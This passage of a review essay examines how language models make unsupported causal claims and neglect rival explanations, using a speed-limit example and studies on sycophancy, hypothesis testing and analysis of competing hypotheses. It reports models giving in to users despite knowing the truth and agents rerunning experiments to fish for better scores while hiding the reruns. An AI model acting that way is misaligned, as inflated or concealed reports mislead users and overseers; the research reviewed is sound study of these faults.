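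Balakavi admits that nobody deleted the salesperson's assurance and ran the same call again, so the results do not prove that the assurance caused the error. Balakavi also works for AmpUp, a company that sells software built on this design. The paper does report a failed prediction. On a second task, checking quotes against company rules, Balakavi forecast at least 85% accuracy but could find no rule that matched more than about 68% of the expected answers. The procedure works only when an exact policy exists and the inputs are enough to apply it, and no city has such a policy for working out how many crashes a speed limit prevents.

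Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did vary how confidently the claim was presented. They took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note giving a wrong answer "according to the verified source". The note flipped between 45% and 88% of the correct answers in seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five models with public weights, a hedged note giving the same wrong answer flipped the fewest answers. So presenting a source as authoritative affects what a model accepts, even when the model can answer correctly unaided. Neither paper tests whether a model discounts a claim after reading that the speaker earns a commission on it, which is the obvious next experiment.

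### Assumptions in the step from data to cause

The council inferred a cause from a crash count. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models make the same kind of inference from data about people. It uses data from three earlier projects that tracked college students' activity, sleep and mood, largely through their phones. Zhu and colleagues selected days when one of these measures fell at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. They had three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, explain each of those days.

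An open prompt asked what may have caused the unusual day. A bounded prompt added instructions to stay within the evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty. The evidence also varied across three levels. At the lowest, the model received only activity, sleep and mood data. The next level added records such as phone use, and the highest added context such as location or the academic calendar. This produced 14,922 explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it named a cause that the evidence did not support. The overreach score is the share of questions answered yes.

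Under the open prompt, the average scores on the three datasets were 0.168, 0.139 and 0.142, or slightly more than two faults per explanation. Models rarely got the order of events wrong. They usually described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. On just the questions about causes, the averages were between 0.30 and 0.39.

The bounded prompt lowered the overall averages to between 0.083 and 0.098. It helped GPT-5-nano most, cutting its score by about 60% in every dataset, while Qwen's score in one dataset fell only from 0.137 to 0.128.

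Giving the models more evidence helped less reliably. In StudentLife, the dataset with the students' own classes and deadlines, the open-prompt average stayed at about 0.17 regardless of how much evidence the models received. In the other two datasets the average fell, but only because Llama's and Qwen's scores fell. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly in both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rich context gives models more material for a story. A model can blame a bad night on a nearby deadline, for example, without evidence that the student lost sleep over it. Given a file on roadworks and petrol prices, a model could likewise use either to explain the fall in crashes without evidence that it was the cause.

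The scores need careful interpretation. A prompt that asks what may have caused something invites guesses, and the rubric can penalize a guess even if the model hedges it, as in "may suggest stress". People also find overreach hard to identify. Two team members independently reviewed 100 explanations and agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. The difference between the prompts is more reliable because each comparison uses the same day, evidence and model.

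### Gaps that the model fills itself

Sometimes an answer needs a fact that neither the user nor any source has provided, and the model writes a plausible one. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), in *Audit-of-Understanding*, try to catch this before the answer exists, using three prompts in a row:

1. List the smallest set of assumptions, facts or subgoals that the question requires, as G1, G2 and so on, without solving it.
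2. Label each one as supported or missing, with a short reason, relying only on what the question states or clearly implies.
3. Answer from the supported items alone, citing them by number. If a critical item is missing, give a conditional answer or explain why no exact answer is possible.

If the speed-limit question includes the crash figures and the date of the change, G1 might be the fall in injury crashes from 200 to 160, G2 the date, and G3 the assumption that nothing else changed. The audit should mark G3 as missing. A better answer than the council's would then be that the limit cut injury crashes by 20% if nothing else changed, and that its effect is otherwise unknown.

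Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that, if the audit makes no mistakes, the answer relies on no unsupported item from the list. This follows almost directly from the design, since the last step uses only items that passed. They also bound the damage from an imperfect audit. In slightly simplified notation, the extra error compared with a perfect audit is at most

Σ βᵢuᵢqᵢ + Σ αᵢpᵢΔᵢ

For item i, βᵢ is the chance that the audit passes it when it is unsupported, uᵢ is the chance that it is unsupported, and qᵢ is the chance that the answer relies on it after it wrongly passes. αᵢ is the chance that the audit rejects the item when it is supported, pᵢ is the chance that the ideal answer needs it, and Δᵢ is the most harm that losing it can do. A lenient audit raises the β terms, and a strict one raises the α terms. Both sums include only items on the list, so if the model never lists "nothing else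 changed", the audit cannot reject it and the proof does not cover the omission.

The experiments tested three small models on maths word problems. With the method, Mistral-7B answered 48%, 64% and 74% of the problems correctly on three datasets, 4 to 8 points better than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The paper's larger gains, of up to 45 points, are over a method that takes the most common of 20 answers, and that method often did worse than ordinary step-by-step prompting. Phi-3.5, the most capable of the three models, improved only marginally. Maths word problems also contain nearly everything the solver needs, and the researchers measured correct answers, not unsupported assumptions. The results therefore show that the procedure can help small models with arithmetic, but are weak evidence that it would identify an unstated premise in a policy memo.

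A cruder version of the idea can make a model perform worse. Madiraju told a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The test used only one prompt and one model, but it suggests that the wording of an audit matters a good deal.

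A model can also leave unstated its assumption about what a passage means. Baidwan (2026), in *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis*, used NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning uploaded documents, to code eight interviews about open teaching, which means labelling passages in order to find themes. Over 12 prompts and 20 logged decisions, the tool gave ambiguous passages a single label without comment. It labelled one passage "philosophical motivation", though "institutional critique" also fitted. When Baidwan asked it to reconsider, it replied that other readings existed. Explicit criteria made it leave some passages uncoded, but it still chose one reading of the ambiguous passages without comment.

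Baidwan also found that NotebookLM retrieved its supporting excerpts after it had produced the codes. A code may match its excerpt and so pass a groundedness check, but the match doesn't show that the passage led to the code. The audit is a student poster about one tool, and the order of text on a screen is an imperfect guide to what happened inside the model. Even so, a reader who sees a code next to a matching quotation will naturally assume that the quotation came first.

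### Which causes researchers have tested

One proposed cause is that a model trained to produce likely text will favour familiar explanations. Sentences like "The limit fell, so crashes fell" and "You slept badly because you were stressed" are common. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found, but it remains conjecture. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would hold the evidence fixed and vary how often an explanation appears in the training text. Allen and Peterson's relabelled dataset provides weak evidence against the proposed cause. The estimates shifted in much the same way when the hospitals were relabelled as shops, so a familiar story about hospital mergers probably did not cause the shift.

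Another proposed cause is training. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them and leave no questions open. Allen and Peterson suggest this as a reason for their results. They add that more capable models may be better at inferring what the user wants, but they did not test either idea.

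If models agree in order to please, they should often still have the right answer available when they give the wrong one. Tang and colleagues tested this in long conversations where a simulated user kept insisting on a falsehood. The four commercial models gave in on 65% to 97% of the questions within 25 turns. Some models write out their reasoning before replying, and in 50% to 89% of the replies analysed, that reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply omitted it.

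*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reaches a similar result by examining the internal state of one model, Minerva-7B. The test paired each of 25 facts with a matching falsehood, worded five ways, for a total of 125 prompts. The model answered 29 wrongly, but in 25 of those cases the true answer could still be read from its internal state, so ignorance does not explain those errors. Wording that presupposed the falsehood misled the model on 18 of the 25 facts, while another wording misled it on only 3.

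A general eagerness to please doesn't fully explain these assumptions either. Kumar and Chopra compared a model's internal activity with and without a note from a source, and then with and without a claim from a user. Each comparison gave them a pattern of activity that they could remove while the model was running. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement by 10.8 points with the source and 41.6 with the user. Two other models behaved similarly. Because the researchers intervened in the models instead of only observing them, this is the best causal evidence available on the subject. It implies that a developer could train a model to disagree with users who are wrong and still leave it deferring to sources such as press releases.

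None of this shows that training on ratings created the tendency. A direct test would compare a model before and after that training. Tang and colleagues came close to this, but they warn against the comparison because the base version of their model, Olmo-3-7B, mostly repeated itself without engaging with the user. On questions that rested on a stereotype, the base version gave way in 8% of conversations, the version trained to follow instructions in 44%, and the version trained to reason in 62%.

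The evidence that training rewards completeness is also circumstantial. On BullshitBench, several families of models objected to nonsense less often with their reasoning modes switched on. Arena suggests this is because reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which uses 20 datasets, likewise reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. The wide differences between developers suggest that training choices matter, but their finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which choice made the difference.

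The last proposed cause is that a written explanation makes its own gaps hard to see. There is some direct evidence of this for automated checkers. Madiraju deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed. They passed between 78% and 99% of the damaged solutions, though some of these passes are defensible because a reader can work out certain missing steps from the rest. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used five models' confidence in their answers to try to detect false presuppositions in 1,000 real Reddit questions, half of which had none. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a model's confidence is almost no guide to whether it has accepted a false premise.

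The claim is still conjecture when applied to human readers. Zhu and colleagues argue that fluent explanations make it hard for people to distinguish what the sensors recorded from what the model added. This is plausible, but their experiment included no readers. An easy test would be to give some residents the council's sentence as it stands, give others the same sentence with "assuming nothing else changed" added, and count how many in each group ask about traffic.

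## Whether models test rival explanations

A resident who asks about traffic has thought of a rival explanation, a different account that would also explain the evidence. The speed-limit case has at least three. Traffic may have fallen across the region, reducing crashes everywhere. The earlier year may have been unusually bad, so a return to normal looks like an improvement. Or the police may have changed how they record injuries and stopped counting some minor crashes.

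The bad-year explanation is easy to underrate. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate of 180 a year, two successive totals will differ by 40 or more about 4% of the time. But councils often act after a bad year, so the year before a new limit may not be typical.

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it fits several explanations and doesn't show which is correct. The totals of 200 and 160 fit the council's account and all three rivals. Some philosophers argue that rival explanations would remain even if people had all possible evidence. The speed-limit case is easier to resolve because ordinary records could distinguish between the explanations.

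| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What the council's account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Less traffic in the region | Crashes also fell on streets that kept the old limit | Crashes on those streets stayed about level |
| An unusually bad earlier year | Totals in the years before it were close to 160 | Those totals were close to 200 |
| A change in recording | Hospitals treated as many crash victims as before | Hospitals treated fewer |

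More than one explanation can be true. If lighter traffic prevented 25 crashes and the new limit prevented 15, the limit worked, but it cut crashes by 7.5%, not 20%.

### Mentioning a rival and testing it

Suppose the model ends its answer with "Other factors, such as traffic, may also have played a part." The resident can at least see from this that the question is open. But the same sentence would fit a memo on almost any policy, and the model can write it without looking anything up.

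Testing the traffic explanation takes more work. The model has to find where its predictions differ from those of the council's explanation, look for a record that bears on the difference, and revise its conclusion if the record contradicts it. If crashes fell by 18% on streets that kept the old limit, the model can no longer credit the new limit with the whole 20% drop.

The geologist T. C. Chamberlin made the classic case for working with several explanations at once in "The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses" (1890). He warned that researchers grow fond of an explanation, as parents do of a child, and then look for facts that suit it. He proposed considering every reasonable explanation from the start, so that none becomes the favourite.

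A list of rival explanations can leave out the true one because nobody has thought of it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. The problem remains even when an analyst rules out every listed rival. Suppose the analyst gives the council's explanation a 40% chance, the three rivals 50% between them, and everything not on the list 10%. If records then rule out the three rivals and have no bearing on the rest, the council's explanation rises to 80%, but the chance that the truth is something unlisted also doubles, to 20%.

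### Listing the rivals

Doctors routinely list rival explanations. They write down the conditions that could account for a patient's symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and then narrow the list with tests.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received information about each case in stages and had to list possible diagnoses, choose tests, name a final diagnosis and plan treatment. Medical students compared the answers with the manual's key. A list of possible diagnoses failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. HealthDay (2026) reports that, on this measure, every model failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions and fewer than 40% of the final-diagnosis questions.

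Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. They may be right, but the failure rate can't establish this, because a list that is too long also fails. The all-or-nothing scoring also widens the gap between differential and final diagnosis. On the study's accuracy measure, which evidently gives partial credit, differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis. The researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not compare the models with doctors, who might also miss an item on many of these lists.

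The newest models in the study, such as Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are no longer current. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, notes that newer models have become better at producing differential diagnoses, and HypoArena shows that models can produce rival explanations when asked. In medicine, though, the model is asked to list possible explanations. When a resident asks only whether the limit worked, the model has to raise other explanations for the figures unprompted.

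### Choosing a test that could fail

A model can choose a test that its explanation is bound to pass. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this problem in people in 1960. He showed them the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. They tended to guess something like "even numbers increasing by two" and to try triples like 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was any increasing sequence. Every triple that fits the narrower guess also fits the actual rule, so these tests could not expose the mistake.

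*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns this into a word game. In one game, the model is given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and might guess that the rule is "vertebrates" when it is "animals". On each of up to 20 turns, the model states its current hypothesis, proposes three more items and is told whether they fit. It can also submit a final guess. Twelve models played 100 games each.

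A positive test proposes an item that fits the model's hypothesis, and a negative test proposes one that doesn't. If the hypothesis is too narrow, covering only some of the items that fit the real rule, only a negative test can refute it, by finding an item that fits the rule but not the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is too broad, covering every item that fits the rule and others that don't, only a positive test can refute it. Positive testing can therefore be rational, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. But it fails when the hypothesis is too narrow, and the games start the model off with examples that encourage narrow hypotheses.

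The council is in the same position if lighter traffic has reduced crashes everywhere. Its hypothesis is that crashes fell on streets with the new limit, but they fell on all streets. If the council checks more streets with the new limit, it will find more decreases, and each will seem to confirm its account. It can find the broader pattern only by checking a street that kept the old limit.

The best-performing model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of its games, and 27% of its tests were positive. The models that don't reason at length before replying found the rule in 33% to 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared individual games, allowing for differences between the models, and estimated that each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of positive tests cuts the odds of finding the rule by about a third.

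The researchers built the games to reward negative tests and observed the models' strategies without changing them, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain from being told to test differently. Negative testing also wasn't enough on its own, because a model could spend its turns testing the wrong kind of rival. GPT-5.2-Chat considered at least one hypothesis about the wording, such as that every item began with the same letter, in 92% of the games it lost.

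### Using the result

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) is the largest study of what models do with their test results. It covers more than 25,000 runs of research agents in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure. Others require it to work out something hidden, such as which ions are in a solution, which it has to identify from a small sample by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates.

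The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. All three models came out in 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of traces. It first marked each step as, for example, a hypothesis, test, evidence or judgement, and quoted the words that supported the label. It then linked the steps, recording for instance that a test addressed a hypothesis or that a result contradicted one. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns. They counted a result with no link to a later step as ignored evidence, and a hypothesis with no link to a test as an untested claim.

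Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and left a claim untested in 53%. They revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. The labels also cover comparing competing hypotheses as evidence arrives, which is close to what Chamberlin recommended. Claude did this in 17% of its traces, GPT-4o in 7% and GPT-OSS in 4%.

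In one trace, Claude was trying to identify a compound from its spectra. It retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures, including the correct one, but then guessed at structures one by one without comparing the candidates or using the list to narrow down the possibilities.

The 68% figure, though, includes any trace in which the agent left even one result unused, so agents that gather more evidence have more chances to ignore some. Claude performed best and tended to make more tool calls than the others, yet it ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS. Some of the ignored results were probably trivial, since the labelling rules treat every tool output as evidence. The labels also cover only what an agent wrote down, and an agent may have used a result without saying so.

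Agents may have been right to keep their beliefs in some of the other 74% of traces, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. A better measure of how often agents wrongly keep a hypothesis is the share of traces in which evidence contradicted it and the agent neither changed it nor considered an alternative. That share was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS.

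There is also some doubt about the labels, so the general pattern is more believable than the exact percentages. Claude labelled its own traces along with those of the other models. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and accepted nearly all of them. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but mostly because they rarely objected to any label. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement, so they seldom objected to the same labels. A passage in the paper's appendix also gives different rates from the main text, with ignored evidence at 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and refutation-driven revision at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o.

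Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what determines whether an agent succeeds. They measured the models' knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions, and used the scores to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained. The domain and the breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They infer that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the faults they found.

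That inference is too strong, because the two scaffolds differ mainly in how an agent expresses its actions. In one, the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, and in the other it makes the calls through a structured interface. Neither requires the agent to list rival explanations or to explain what it did with each result. Two scaffolds this similar will account for little of the variation, even if a very different one could account for more.

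Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the problem has a deeper cause. The researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from earlier runs. In the hypothesis-driven tasks, success rates rose only when agents inherited nearly all of a successful run. When agents inherited most of a failed run on the ion and spectra tasks, their success rate fell to 12% or less. They seem to have great difficulty abandoning a wrong explanation already in their history, although agents on the ion task may also have inherited a nearly used-up sample.

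Agents can correct themselves under other conditions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared papers, data and messages for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. About two-thirds of the agents in the whole experiment ran on Claude models. Their studies came with code, so an agent could check a doubtful result by running it again, whereas a city can't repeat last year with its old speed limit to check the effect of a new one.

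### Chance and faulty measurement as rivals

Chance and the way the data were collected are rival explanations worth considering for a pattern in almost any dataset.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) tested three models on data in which a supposed cause made no difference. In such data, the effect is equally common with and without the cause:

P(effect | cause) = P(effect | no cause)

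None of the models consistently answered that there was no causal link, though Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest. They were no more cautious when the variables had invented names, so familiar stories about causes can't fully explain the errors. However, these are old models, and the statistical test shows only that they didn't always report no causation. It doesn't measure how far wrong their answers were.

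Newer models have made related mistakes in real research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better way to train models. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary randomly between runs, so picking the best of many can make a useless method look effective. Both models reported inflated results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

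Both models were aware of the rival explanation, that the gains could be due to chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Prompting them to consider this explanation would have given them no new information.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that looks more like an oversight. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It could have tested the rival explanation, that its own setting caused the failures, by raising the limit and running the experiment again.

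The most recent round of Epoch's tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An analyst who relies on a first attempt is unlikely to have compared several explanations, but the tests cover many other skills, including graphic design, and don't measure how often a current model leaves a rival explanation untested.

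### Whether a good final answer is enough

One could reply that whether a model tests rival explanations doesn't matter if its answers are right. People often reach sound conclusions through untidy reasoning, and nobody rejects a correct diagnosis because the doctor didn't write down the alternatives.

The agent study gives this reply some support. Agents ignored evidence most often in tasks that mainly require following a procedure, where 82% of traces contained an unused result. They also did best on these tasks, and the leading combinations of model and scaffold scored close to perfect on some of them. If an agent builds a working simulation, it doesn't matter that the agent never used a list of files. More generally, when someone can check an answer directly and easily, how the agent reached it matters much less.

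But the final answers weren't reliably good in tasks that depend on choosing between explanations. On the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, even the best combination scored below 60%. Agents also struggled to repeat their successes, with a less than 5% chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts at the same problem. In the word games, too, how a model tested its hypotheses was a good predictor of whether it would find the rule.

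In the medical study, models that failed to list the possible diagnoses often named the correct one later, which seems to favour the reply, but by then they had more information. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, explains that models went on to the next stage with new findings even after failing at the list. In a clinic, the list helps the doctor decide which tests to order. In the study, the case writers had already chosen the findings that would separate the possible diagnoses. A model that answers the resident has to make that choice itself, because nobody will give it the crash totals for streets that kept the old limit.

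Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent ignores contrary evidence and still gets the right answer, its reliability on new problems is unknown and its process cannot justify the resulting knowledge. A reliabilist would look to the agent's track record instead, but that record is hard to build here because a city seldom learns how many crashes it would have had under the old limit. The resident therefore has little to judge by except the comparison of explanations in the text, and even that can mislead, since some agents notice that evidence is missing and keep their answer anyway.

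## Procedures for comparing rival explanations

Intelligence analysts often have to judge another government's intentions from scraps of unreliable information, most of which fit several explanations. Heuer (1999) gave them a procedure for this, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Researchers have since built parts of it into software for language models.

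### The eight steps

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer tries to break much the same habit that Chamberlin warned about. Analysts look for evidence that fits the answer they suspect is right and stop when they find some, even though most of that evidence also fits other answers.

Step 1 is to list every reasonable explanation before judging any of them, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. The speed-limit case has four: the new limit, less traffic, an unusually bad earlier year, and a change in how the police record injuries. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because it is unproven, because nobody will then look for evidence of it. The council's press release gives no sign of a change in recording but doesn't rule one out, so that explanation stays on the list.

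Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions and any missing evidence. For each explanation, the analyst asks what else should be visible if it were true. For example, if the speed limit worked, drivers should have slowed down. If the city has roadside sensors but its release gives only crash totals, the analyst should note that speed data is missing.

In step 3, the analyst makes a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and fills it in one row at a time. Suppose the analyst has found that crashes also fell in neighbouring cities and that hospitals treated fewer crash victims.

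| Evidence | New limit | Less traffic | Bad earlier year | Change in recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes fell from 200 to 160 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The council credits the limit | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Crashes fell by a similar share in neighbouring cities | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Hospitals treated fewer crash victims | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

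Working along the rows shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The evidence in the first two rows of the table is undiagnostic. A council would probably credit its own policy whatever had caused the fall.

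Step 4 is to reword the explanations if necessary and move any evidence that doesn't help distinguish between them to a separate list. This removes the first two rows, which contain the council's entire case.

In step 5, the analyst looks down each column for inconsistencies. The explanation with the fewest is probably the most likely. Here that is less traffic, which has none. Heuer gives the consistent entries much less weight, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation. He calls the count a rough ranking and leaves the decision to the analyst. An analyst who disagrees with the table has probably left something out of it and should add it.

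The last three steps deal with how far to trust the result. In step 6, the analyst rechecks the few pieces of evidence that decide the result. If the neighbouring cities lowered their limits in the same year, a fall in crashes there would fit the council's account. In step 7, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is, not just the most likely one. In step 8, the analyst names future observations that would change the judgment. For example, if traffic returns to its old level next year and crashes stay near 160, the lower limit deserves more credit for the fall in crashes.

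### Putting numbers in the table

"Consistent" and "inconsistent" are crude labels. Heuer suggests a refinement for some cases, which is to estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Bayes' rule then says how far the evidence should move the odds between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | limit) ÷ P(evidence | traffic)

Suppose the resident starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the limit, rather than lighter traffic, caused the fall in crashes. If these are the only two possibilities, there is a 75% chance that the limit was the cause. A fall from 200 to 160 is about equally likely under both explanations, say 0.7 each. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. The crash figures are therefore no reason to favor either explanation over the other, even if the model cites them accurately.

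A similar fall in neighbouring cities, by contrast, has a probability of perhaps 0.1 if the limit was the cause, since the limit applies in only one city, and 0.6 if traffic fell across the region. The odds that the limit was the cause become 3 × 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, or 1 to 2, so the probability drops from 75% to 33%.

The same check could have helped the council. If crashes had not fallen next door, the two probabilities would have been 0.9 and 0.4, and the odds would have risen to 6.75 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

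These probabilities are judgments, so step 6 applies to them too. If the neighbouring cities might have had their own road-safety campaigns, the 0.1 could be 0.3, and the final odds would be 3 to 2 in favour of the limit. The two explanations are equally likely at 0.2, so readers can see that the conclusion depends on whether this probability is above or below 0.2.

Counting inconsistencies can mislead. Suppose the analyst finds two more items that count slightly against the traffic explanation, each with a probability of 0.4 under it and 0.5 under the limit. Traffic now has two inconsistencies and the limit has one, so the count favours the limit. But multiplying 0.5 by 1.25 twice gives odds of 0.78 for the limit over traffic, which still favours traffic.

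Multiplying the odds by a factor for each item of evidence assumes that each item adds something new. If a second neighbouring city has the same fall but shares roads and weather with the first, a fall in one makes a fall in the other likely under either explanation. The second city then adds little, and applying another factor of one sixth, which would take the odds to 1 to 12, would overstate the evidence. Similarly, a model that retrieves five articles about the same regional decline could count that decline five times.

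### Whether the method helps people

Heuer's chapter cites no trial of ACH, though it calls the method "proven", and later trials have been discouraging. In 2004, Cheikes and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It did so only for participants with no professional experience of analysis.

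*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with colleagues from the same cohort who had not. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability judgments were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the errors by 61%.

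One possible reason is that the table helps people spot diagnostic evidence but lets them combine it only by counting inconsistencies. If so, the method might suit a language model better than a person, since the model could estimate the probability in each cell and ordinary code could multiply the probabilities. Calculating the verdict in code would also prevent the model from choosing a verdict first and filling in the cells to match, which it can do when it writes the whole table and the verdict in a single answer.

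### HypoArena and structured techniques

A direct trial would give models the same evidence with and without the table and compare their answers with a known cause. The closest large test, HypoArena, instead measures the quality of the hypotheses. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this benchmark of 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations. For each case, a language model removed the conclusions from an expert document, such as an accident report, and kept the facts. The model under test had to propose hypotheses from those facts, with evidence or a test plan for each. The hypotheses from the original document served as a hidden reference.

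A judge model compared answers to the same case two at a time, and the researchers converted the wins and ties into ratings centred on 1,500. Of the 15 models tested, three rated above the reference's 1,590: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1,654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1,653) and GPT-5.4 (1,631). All three have since been superseded.

These three models outranked the reference hypotheses, which GPT-5.4 extracted from the documents. The reference is therefore GPT-5.4's version of what the experts thought, and outranking it doesn't establish that the models beat the experts. The reference's rank also depends on how the judging works. It fell from fourth to seventh with a different judge model, but came first when the original judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Human experts' rankings mostly agreed with the judge's, though much less so in biomedicine. The judge assessed qualities such as insight,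 breadth and fit with the facts, but none of these comparisons required a hypothesis to be true.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose from 12 structured techniques and apply several in sequence. These included the ACH table, devil's advocacy (building the strongest case against the leading hypothesis), and the premortem, in which the model assumes that its leading hypothesis has turned out to be wrong and works backwards to find the mistake.

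The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost 60. A model's performance without the techniques hardly predicted whether they would help it.

The type of task seems to matter more. In finance, computer failures and accidents, where the models could submit several hypotheses, the average rating rose for 11 of the 15 models. In the three scientific fields, where they could submit only one, it fell for 12 of the 15. Opus 4.6 lost at least 74 points in every scientific field and no more than 18 in any other field. This split is tentative because it comes from averaging the published ratings by field, and many of the changes are small.

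It does fit what Zhong and colleagues noticed in the models' working, where some models developed several plausible lines of reasoning and then reduced them to a final answer that was too narrow. A memo on the speed limit could fail in the same way, with four explanations in the notes and only the council's in the text.

Each model chose its own techniques, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ACH table. It also provides little evidence about comparing rivals in 625 of the 988 cases, because these called for a single hypothesis.

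### A registry of beliefs

Heuer valued the ACH table partly as an audit trail that shows how an analyst reached a judgment. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, give research agents something similar, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which consists of a registry and tools for changing it. When an agent proposes a hypothesis, it must state a probability that it is true and give a reason. The registry records every later change in a log that the agent cannot edit.

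The software enforces several rules:

- The probability can change only when the agent attaches a piece of evidence. If that evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was sound.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less.
- It can shelve a hypothesis that it has no way of testing further, but it must say why.
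- It can refine or merge hypotheses only after they have some evidence attached or have reached a verdict.

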